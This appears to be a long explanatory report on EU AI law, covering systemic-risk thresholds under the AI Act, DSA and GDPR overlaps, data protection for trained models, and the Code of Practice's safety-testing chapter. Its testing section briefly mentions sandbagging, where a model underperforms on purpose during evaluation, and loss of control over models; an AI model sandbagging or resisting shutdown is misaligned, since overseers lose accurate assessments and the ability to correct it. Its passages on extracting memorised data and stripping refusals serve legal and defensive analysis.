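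The Commission is much more lenient with companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises them, such a company becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it needs to document only its own changes and the new data it used. For the Llama model above, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning the same model on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the original training compute.

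This spares thousands of ordinary businesses from duties meant for large developers. But it is a poor guide to danger, because fine-tuning on that scale can be enough to undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Someone could do this to an open model and put it back on the market, greatly changing its risks with very little compute.

### Does the definition fit the risks?

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act, despite being newer, identifies systemic risk less well than the DSA does. They object mainly to the words "specific to", which they read in three ways.

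On the first reading, a risk counts as systemic only if its whole category is specific to the most advanced models. Almost no risk would meet that test, and even cyberattacks and disinformation would fall outside the definition, because older models can also help with them, though less well.

The second reading compares levels of risk. Help with biological weapons would count if the most advanced models gave an attacker significantly more of it than earlier models did. But a risk that earlier models posed equally would not count, however high it was.

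The third reading only requires the risk to come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if many other models share them. The ability to write fluent text would count, so the definition would cover large-scale discrimination and "hallucinations", the false statements that models present as fact. Hacker and colleagues would prefer this result, but they concede that the second reading fits the Act better, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute, and the guidelines treat these capabilities as particular to the leading models.

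Hacker and colleagues cite research that found hallucination rates of 40% for the language model GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If models make fewer false statements as they advance, hallucination is hardly specific to the best of them, and so is hard to count as a systemic risk under the second reading. It might still qualify if people believe a better model's mistakes more readily, but Hacker and colleagues call this a "narrow road". They are more confident that discrimination qualifies, although the evidence on whether larger models are more biased is mixed. Their argument relies largely on the wider use of advanced models, which seems to be a matter of reach more than capability, since a mediocre model with as many users would raise the same concern.

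The market condition causes a different problem. If an AI system spread lies about a minority group, the harm to people's dignity would be obvious, but the effect on the EU market would be much less so. The condition may come from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the EU's main treaty, which lets the EU harmonise rules for its internal market, but the DSA has the same legal basis and no such condition. Hacker and colleagues propose reading "market" broadly, as a space that fundamental rights help to constitute, and dropping the condition when lawmakers next revise the definition. Article 3(65) gives the broad reading some support, since it says that harm to fundamental rights can cause the market impact, but a regulator would still have to argue that discrimination matters for trade.

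They also point to serious harm from models far less advanced than the frontier ones. For example, ordinary image generators have produced sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Lawmakers have since dealt with that example outside the systemic-risk rules, by adding it to the list of banned practices in July 2026, but the harm was already widespread by then. Systemic-risk duties exist partly to make providers look for such harms before they spread.

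### A biology model outside the class

A model that is advanced but specialised poses the opposite difficulty. ESM3 is a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared its abilities with the seven steps an attacker would need to complete to use a biological weapon, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. These judgements were subjective and based on the model's documentation, not experiments, and the comparison groups obstacles such as getting materials and a laboratory into a single step. Researchers disagree about how much such tools would help an attacker in practice.

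The Act's duties probably do not apply to ESM3, however large the risk. ESM3 works with proteins and does not generate human language, so it fails the guidelines' quick test for a general-purpose model. It also closely resembles one of the guidelines' examples of a model outside the rules, a model of weather or physical systems. Only a general-purpose model can be classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

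The model's training compute does not put it in the systemic-risk class either. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. That figure looks wrong, because the rule of thumb gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the 771 billion training tokens they report. It probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model falls below even the 10²³ threshold, and the case for regulating it has to rest entirely on its capabilities.

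The text of the Act leaves some room for that. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Recital 110 names the lowering of barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies:

- The Commission could interpret "generality" to include a wide range of tasks within one science, and then designate ESM3.
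- It could rewrite its guidelines to drop or relax the language test.
- Lawmakers could let the Commission designate dangerous models that are not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses.

They consider designation the easiest remedy in the short term, preferably together with new guidelines. Designation would be quick, but it would require a very broad reading of "general", and a company could reasonably ask the Court of Justice whether a tool for designing proteins is general-purpose in any ordinary sense. An amendment would take longer but avoid that dispute.

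### The case for a bright line, and the alternatives

Despite these problems, compute has practical advantages as a measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas capabilities can't be tested until there is a model. Two people with the same records should also arrive at about the same figure, while they might disagree about which models are "the most advanced". Because compute is expensive, a high threshold keeps most small companies out of the class without anyone having to examine what they are building. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability and defends it mainly because providers can estimate it easily.

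Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. They see nothing wrong with limiting the duties to large or recent models to have a clear rule, spare small companies or save regulators' time. But they object that the Act builds the limit into the definition of systemic risk, as though other models could not cause it. They would define the risk broadly and state separately which providers must assess it. This is persuasive, and the change would matter even if the Act covered the same companies, because they could no longer disregard a serious risk by arguing that older models share it.

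Benchmarks, standard tests of a model's abilities, measure capability more directly than compute does, and Article 51 already lets the Commission add them. They catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. But developers can train for a known test, and a test that separates good models from excellent ones soon becomes too easy. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research service, examines another option, reach. Reach works for the DSA because the risks that law covers grow with a platform's audience, but it is a poor measure of the risk from a model that a thief copies before release or that one capable attacker uses alone.

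Regulators could also use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better predictions give lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. This means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

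A law could place a model in the class once its perplexity on a fixed set of texts fell below a chosen level. Unlike a compute threshold, this test would reflect better training methods as well as more computation. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could build a far more capable model and still stay outside the class. The AI Act's compute total at least includes reinforcement learning.

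None of these measures works well alone. It would be sensible to keep compute as an early warning and use benchmarks and reach to correct it, and Annex XIII already allows most of that. This approach does require the Commission to use its power to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold but turns out to be dangerous.

### When a DSA assessment can stand in for an AI Act one

The DSA and the AI Act overlap when a company builds a model into a very large online platform or search engine. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* counts 28 services in the DSA's top class after that day's decisions. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI's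 new DSA duties start in January 2027.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent such a company from doing the same work twice. The DSA already makes these services manage the risks of any AI built into them, so regulators should presume that the company has also met the matching duties in the AI Act. The presumption fails if a model turns out to pose a significant systemic risk outside the DSA's scope (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 118*). A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no rule by itself, so it is uncertain how much this one would protect a company.

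MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* notes that a platform may have to duplicate work by preparing separate documents about the same AI system for each law. The Commission's November 2025 review of the DSA found that the AI Act was among the laws that most often raised questions of overlap.

But a DSA assessment covers how harm spreads among the users of a service, while an AI Act assessment covers how it passes from a model into other products. In a DSA assessment of ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI might examine whether search gives false voting dates or takes readers away from newspapers. It would have little reason to examine whether a thief could copy the model, or what other companies' products might do with it. It is also unclear whether the DSA assessment must cover the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may have to assess it as a "related system", but they note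 that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that a chat need not involve a web search.

Hacker and colleagues add that some risks arise only from combining a model with a platform. A model that occasionally invents facts becomes a much larger problem when a search engine places those inventions above its ordinary results for millions of people. They want a "reciprocal" analysis, in which the platform's assessment covers what the model changes and the model's assessment covers where the platform puts it. Without this, they argue, the presumption in Recital 118 has little justification.

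The July 2026 amendment partly coordinates enforcement of the DSA and the AI Act. Recital 32 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for judging AI systems in these services. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission's DSA staff may ask the AI Office for its opinion but need not. Under the same recital, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This will make a joint assessment harder when a company has something to hide.

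## From December 2024: where AI duties meet data protection law

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a company that trains a model on writing about real people is a controller under the GDPR as well as a provider under the AI Act. But many GDPR duties are easiest to apply to a database, where a company can delete a customer by removing a row. A trained model has no such row to remove, because all the training data jointly shaped its parameters.

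In September 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead GDPR authority for several global technology companies, asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common EU position on this. National authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR through the EDPB, but they did not yet agree about AI models. Hamburg's authority, for example, had argued in July that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted in December, takes a different view. It guides the national authorities but does not bind the EU's Court of Justice.

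### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a model is anonymous, its developer does not need a legal basis to copy, sell or run it. The developer needs one only for personal data outside the model, such as what users type in. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous.

The EDPB rejected the idea that every trained model is anonymous. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and someone may be able to extract it. For instance, a language model given the first words of an email signature from its training data may complete it with a real phone number. An attacker can also test whether a model's predictions about a particular record are unusually confident, since this suggests that the record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one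 disease, a person's presence in that data reveals their diagnosis.

Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that someone extracts their data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Access also matters, so a model might pass if only a company's employees can use it but fail if anyone can download it. Some models fail by design, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

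The developer has to supply the evidence. An authority would look at how the developer chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. It would also check how the model performed against known attacks. Good results show only that the model resists those attacks. If the documents do not support the claim, the authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

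This is a demanding standard for a large language model, because it applies to each person separately. A model that has memorised one woman's home address fails, even if it reveals nothing about anyone else. Most developers of large language models should probably assume that the GDPR applies to the model itself. A credit-scoring formula with 50 parameters, trained on 200,000 loans, has a much better chance of passing, since it has little room to store details about any one borrower. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the relevant evidence.

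### When legitimate interest can justify training

The EDPB also explained how a developer can rely on legitimate interests, the most likely legal basis for training. The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify. It must then show that it needs the personal data. If a model trained without personal data would serve the purpose, the developer must not use any, and if a smaller amount would be enough, it must use less.

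The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against those of the people in the data. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts a public review under her own name is in a different position from someone whose photographs a friend uploaded without telling her. A line in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to show that people could expect the processing.

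If the balance goes against the developer, the developer can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. It might replace real names with invented ones, let anyone opt out without giving a reason, or wait between collecting the data and training on them so that people have time to object. These measures count as extra safeguards only where the GDPR does not already require them. The EDPB thus accepted that training on personal data can be lawful, but it did not say that any particular company's training was lawful.

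### If the training was unlawful

An authority that finds that a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase some or all of the training data. It can also order the developer to erase the model itself if that is proportionate. It is harder to determine how the unlawful training affects later uses of a model that is not erased.

Suppose a developer trained a model on medical records from a data breach, and the model still contains personal data. If the developer keeps using the model, the breach counts against it whenever it relies on legitimate interests. If a bank acquires the model, the bank must carry out its own appropriate check, including where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. The riskier the bank's use, the more thorough the check should be.

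The AI Act helps the bank somewhat, because the declaration of conformity for a high-risk system includes a statement that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB lets authorities consider this declaration but does not treat it as conclusive, since the provider writes it.

The result changes if the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. This could reward developers for training on data unlawfully and anonymising the model afterwards. Authorities can still act against the original training, including by ordering the model's deletion, but deletion would be harder to justify as proportionate once the model contains no personal data.

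### Scraping the web

Developers get much of their training data by scraping, or using software to copy web pages in bulk. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) apply the GDPR to private companies that scrape data or reuse data others scraped for them. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October.

The draft rules out consent in nearly all cases but is more flexible about notices. A developer that scrapes 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website instead of contacting everyone. If it scrapes recent messages from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, it must inform them individually.

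Technical barriers affect the balancing test. Many websites have a robots.txt file, which lists pages that automated programs should not visit. Under the draft, people whose content is on a site that uses such a file and openly forbids AI training would not reasonably expect developers to scrape it. The law firm Pinsent Masons concludes that a developer cannot justify scraping such a site merely on the grounds that its content is public. But the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent.

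Sensitive data are the hardest part, since a broad scrape will almost certainly pick up some posts about illness, religion or politics. The EDPB borrows a solution from *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines. The Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the search engine has to check a link when the person concerned asks it to.

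The EDPB would let a developer use similar reasoning if its activity resembles a search engine's, it collects sensitive data only incidentally, and it cannot reliably identify that data beforehand. The developer must also filter its sources, delete any sensitive data it finds, test the model against attacks, and monitor and filter the model's output.

These conditions make the draft more lenient than a literal reading of the GDPR. They also make it stricter than the ruling it relies on, because a developer's duty would start before collection, while a search engine's starts with a request. The comparison is also weak at a more basic level, because a search engine can remove a link but developers, as the EDPB itself accepts, cannot easily remove data from a trained model. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, slides from a 2026 conference, notes that the pending GDPR amendments would instead create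 an express exemption for "residual" sensitive data.

Some critics find the draft too strict, and others find it too lenient. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on a legal blog, objects that the EDPB admits some duties are impractical but does not always adjust its requirements. Zyte, a company that sells scraping services, criticises the draft in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark*. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, thinks scraping for AI training is nearly always illegal and wants the EDPB to say more firmly when it is.

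EPIC also objects that the draft leaves out data brokers who scrape for general resale. The GDPR still applies to those brokers, and a developer that buys their data needs its own legal basis. But the objection has merit, because much of the EDPB's advice is about what to exclude before collection, and a developer buying an existing dataset is too late to follow that advice.

### The missing joint guidelines

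The Commission and the EDPB have promised joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, but they appear not to have published even a draft by early December 2026. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* that the guidelines would come in early 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that a draft would follow in the coming months. In June, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels* that the final version could arrive by the end of the year.

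Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, has said the guidelines will cover transparency, risk assessment, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. Until the guidelines appear, companies have to work from the two laws themselves, which overlap in at least six places.

### Impact assessments: overlap

The bank with the credit-scoring system must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under the GDPR because it systematically profiles people and uses the results to make significant decisions about them. From December 2027 it will also need a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the AI Act. That article covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing and assessing risk in life and health insurance.

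| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The bank, as controller | The bank, as deployer |
| When | Before the processing starts, which can mean before training | Before the first use of the system |
| What it asks | What data the bank will process and why, whether it needs them, what the risks are and how it will reduce them | How, how long and how often the bank will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if harm occurs |
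| Who receives it | Usually nobody; the data protection authority if a high risk would remain | The market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the financial supervisor |

In the DPIA, the bank might list salaries, past loans and current-account transactions as its inputs. It would have to ask whether it needs the transactions, which may reveal a customer's illness or religion. It would also consider the risk that an outdated debt record leads to a refusal, and plan a way for applicants to correct the record.

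In the FRIA, the bank would state that it will score every online application for a personal loan, and how many years it will do this. It would identify recent immigrants as a group that the scoring may harm because their credit histories are short. It would describe how loan officers can overrule a score, how a refused applicant can complain, and who in the bank can suspend the system.

Under Article 27(4), where the bank's DPIA already meets one of the FRIA's requirements, the FRIA only has to complement it. The description of the processing, the affected groups and the risk of discrimination should mostly carry over. The bank would probably have to add the period and frequency of use and a fuller account of oversight and complaints. It must also send the FRIA's results to the supervisor using the AI Office's template, even if it has never shared the DPIA outside the bank.

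According to Pažereckaitė, the joint guidelines could let organisations cover both assessments in one document. That seems sensible, provided the document still examines whether the bank should be processing these data at all. Only the DPIA covers that directly, as an FRIA mostly starts from the assumption that the system will be used.

Pažereckaitė also said that an organisation that needs an FRIA will most likely need a DPIA, but that the reverse is not always true. For example, a private employer that uses an AI tool to rank job applicants must carry out a DPIA, but Article 27 does not require an FRIA, even though the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. Article 26 does require the employer to use the vendor's instructions for the tool in its DPIA. This partly solves the earlier problem of employers having to assess software they could not understand.

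### The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores

The bank must also decide whether its scores fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice gave the leading judgment on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

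The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the woman could not have relied on either company to explain the score, because the lender had not calculated it and SCHUFA would have had no duty under Article 22 to explain it.

The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, whereas the bank calculates its own. But the reasoning makes it hard for the bank to avoid Article 22 just by putting a loan officer at the end of the process. If officers depart from the score in two of 1,000 cases, the score determines the outcome. The Court set no percentage, so the bank should record how often officers disagree with the score and why. If Article 22 applies, the decision must fall within one of its exceptions, and the bank must usually offer human review.

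### Systemic risk under the DSA and the DPIA

Large platforms face a similar overlap between the GDPR and the DSA. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), which the board finalised in September 2026, address the systemic-risk assessments that the largest platforms and search engines must make. In the EDPB's view, if a service identifies a systemic risk, the GDPR probably requires a DPIA. Data protection measures such as collecting less data may also reduce the systemic risk, and so help the service comply with both laws.

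This matters for AI companies now that the Commission has designated ChatGPT under the DSA. If OpenAI finds that ChatGPT's search function exposes users' private interests, for example, it should expect to need a DPIA. But not every systemic risk under the AI Act implies that a DPIA is needed. A model's ability to help hackers attack a power grid may be very dangerous, but not because of how anyone processes personal data.

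The EDPB also did not rule out that a platform's recommendation system takes "decisions" under Article 22 when it selects content for a user, especially where the consequences for the user could be serious. As in the SCHUFA judgment, the EDPB looked beyond who formally decides. The EDPB (2026) received 33 responses to the first draft and reports that companies and business associations focused on Article 22, among other things.

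### Testing for bias: conflict

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but they may need sensitive data to do it. Suppose a bank approves 70% of majority applicants and 50% of applicants from an ethnic minority that makes up a quarter of the total. Its overall approval rate is 65%, and the bank cannot see the difference between the groups unless it knows who belongs to which. Leaving ethnicity out of the model does not solve this, since a postcode can act as a substitute. The GDPR generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, so the duty to look for bias and the duty to avoid sensitive data conflict. (Sex and age are not sensitive data under the GDPR, so the bank can test for bias against women or older people more easily.)

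A narrow exception in Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this was "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider had to record why it needed the data, protect them, restrict access, keep them from other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

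In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this provision with a new Article 4a, which would apply to all AI systems and models and to deployers as well as providers. It also proposed weakening "strictly necessary" to "necessary". In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, supported the wider scope in principle, because a system outside the high-risk list can still discriminate, and undetected bias may harm more people than testing for it does.

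But they had several objections:

- For systems that are not high-risk, the exception should apply only where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm.
- Lawmakers should keep the standard of strict necessity for everyone.
- The text should make clear whether it gives organisations a duty to look for bias or only permission, and lawmakers should add examples of systems outside the high-risk tier that would justify using sensitive data.
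- Data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing.

Lawmakers accepted the objection about necessity. Roccia reports that the version Parliament approved in June 2026 allows the processing only where it is "strictly necessary", whether or not the system is high-risk. Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, said at the conference where Pažereckaitė spoke that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

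Article 4a removes much of the legal conflict, but most banks still do not know their customers' ethnicity. Applicants may be reluctant to state it on a loan form, and guessing it from names produces errors that are likely to be worst for small groups. If a bank asked for volunteers, it would learn only about the people willing to answer.

### Logs and documentation: conflict

The AI Act's logging requirements are in tension with data minimisation as well as erasure. The bank can comply with both laws, but it has to decide what to record and for how long.

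The AI Act generally requires providers and deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and banks keep theirs with the records that financial law requires. If an applicant asks a bank to erase her data after two months, the bank can keep the required log entries, but the logging duty does not justify keeping her whole application.

Article 12 of the Act makes this harder than necessary because it specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. To respect data minimisation when logging a credit score, the bank might record a customer number, the score, the model version and whether an officer overruled it, and store names separately. But an engineer investigating a wrong score may also need the salary and debts that went into it, which the applicant would like the bank to delete.

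Documentation causes less trouble because, although a provider must keep its technical file for ten years, the file describes the training data and does not have to contain every record. Some evidence can also serve both laws. For example, results from tests of whether attackers can extract training data can support both a claim of anonymity under the GDPR and the cybersecurity part of the AI Act file.

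### Erasure and correction in a trained model: gap

A person's right to erasure extends to personal data in a model that is not anonymous. Deleting the person's data from the training set does not change a model the developer has already trained. The developer could retrain the model without the data, which may cost millions of euros for a large model. It could also add an output filter, which blocks certain answers before users see them, but the data would remain in the model, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

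Researchers are also working on unlearning, which tries to adjust a model's parameters so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on the data. In its scraping draft, the EDPB treats unlearning as a possible alternative to filters and retraining if it can eventually guarantee deletion. For now, the EDPB suggests that developers let people report memorised data and explain how to reproduce the problem.

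Correction can be even harder. If a chatbot gives the wrong birthday for a local politician, its training data may not contain that error, because the model may have produced a plausible date from general patterns. In that case, the developer has no record to correct. It can block the answer or let the chatbot look the date up, but neither changes what the model would produce on its own.

The AI Act does little to help a person about whom a chatbot gives false information. Its accuracy requirement covers high-risk systems and concerns their general performance, so a chatbot that is right about almost everyone can still be wrong about one person. The GDPR does give that person a right, and the main problem is fulfilling it. Developers have no reliable and affordable way to do so, and an order to delete the whole model would be disproportionate to most individual requests.

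### Transparency notices: overlap

A loan applicant will receive information under both laws. The GDPR requires the bank to tell her who it is, why it is processing her data, on what legal basis, for how long, and what rights she has. If Article 22 applies, the bank must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Under the AI Act, it must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help decide on her loan.

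The bank can put all of this in one notice. Pažereckaitė thinks meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help an organisation show that it complies with the GDPR. But Geering points out that GDPR notices aim to help people exercise their rights, while openness about AI can build trust in the technology. An applicant who reads only "we use AI" would not learn how to challenge an incorrect debt record.

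For most kinds of high-risk system, Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation after a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly harms them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it also protects a loan applicant when a loan officer carefully considered the score before deciding. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR often will provide it, because the Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce an automated credit assessment.

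Model developers face a similar overlap. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and the EDPB's scraping draft calls for a public GDPR notice that lists sources as fully as possible. A single list could serve both, but only the GDPR notice has to include instructions for objecting.

### AI agents: gap

Most of these rules assume that a company can say in advance which data it will use. But with an AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, this often becomes clear only during the task. If a user asks an agent to rearrange a trip, it may search her email for the booking and, in doing so, read a friend's message about his divorce.

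The AI Act gives the friend little protection. A general assistant is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for a listed use, and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI does not help someone who never deals with it. The GDPR offers more protection because it applies to the company that runs the agent, even if the household exemption covers the user. But the company may have no practical way to inform the friend, and data minimisation is hard to apply to a program that must read a message to determine whether it is relevant.

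The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, shows how quickly this has become a practical problem. Several companies had planned to train models on data that agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. The Irish regulator told them this would breach the GDPR, and they promised not to do it. Several companies also promised the regulator not to train on sensitive data, though talks on that continue. These commitments address the worst case, in which a private message becomes part of a model and is hard to remove. When no training takes place, they do not settle what an agent may read or how long its operator may keep the results.

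## From July 2025: safety testing, documentation and outside checks

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to find out whether those models could help someone attack a power grid. Its duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. To meet these duties, providers can follow a Code of Practice that the EU published about three weeks earlier.

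### What model providers must do

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request
- give companies that build AI systems on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act
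- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect notices in which copyright holders reserve their rights
- publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template

The duty to inform other companies fills part of a gap in the older law. Suppose a small vendor builds a hiring tool on a large language model and has to tell employers where the tool may fail. The vendor can test the tool on sample CVs, but it may not know how little Romanian text the model's developer used in training. Article 53 requires the developer to share basic information about the model but lets it protect its trade secrets.

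Providers of open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities or for other companies, as long as they publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

The AI Office published its template for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts that some of these providers can no longer find out what data they trained on. They don't have to retrain old models because of this, but they must disclose and justify what is missing.

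*Article 55* adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a copy of the text on its website. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

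### Choosing the risks and testing for them

The Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters help any provider comply with Article 53. The third chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers Article 55, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it.

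A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework, which is its general plan for managing systemic risk. The framework describes when the company will run quick tests during development, what levels of risk it recognises, and which safeguards each level requires. The company also estimates when it will have a model above the highest risk level its models have reached so far. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing its model, send the AI Office an unredacted copy, and review the framework at least once a year.

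The company then identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
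- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests many candidates, including discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. But these must meet the Act's "specific to" condition, so a company could leave out discrimination by arguing that older models discriminate too. It can't use that argument to avoid examining the four specified risks.

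For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a criminal with little training using the model to break into a hospital's network. The company then gathers evidence from published research, past incidents and expert interviews, and tests the model. It could give the model practical hacking tasks, or compare how well novices do with and without the model's help.

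Such tests can easily underestimate a model. A model trained to refuse requests for hacking tools will score badly on a hacking test, even though a criminal who got around the refusals might find it very capable. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools of the attacker in the scenario. Testers should get access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also reduce the risk of "sandbagging", in which a model performs badly on purpose.

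The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model tries 20 times to break into a practice network and fails every time. A model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Twenty failures therefore can't rule out a 14% success rate, which would be alarming if a criminal could make thousands of attempts. The Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and lists adequate sample sizes as one way to show this. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

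A rigorous test can still mislead if the real setting is different. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending machine run by Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the model and its oversight, the system did much better in the company's own offices than it had in an earlier trial. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The Code requires evaluations to be a good guide to behaviour outside the test, and suggests that companies document how the test setting differs from the real one. It also requires companies to keep monitoring the model after release.

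### Deciding what risk is acceptable

The company compares its results with risk tiers that it has defined itself. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. For cyber offence, a company might choose these:

| Tier | What the model can do | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find known flaws in a practice network with an expert's guidance | Release it with ordinary safeguards |
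| 2 | Break into a poorly defended practice network without help | Release it with close monitoring and blocks on hacking requests |
| 3 | Break into a well-defended practice network without help in at least half of its attempts | Keep it off the market until stronger safeguards exist |

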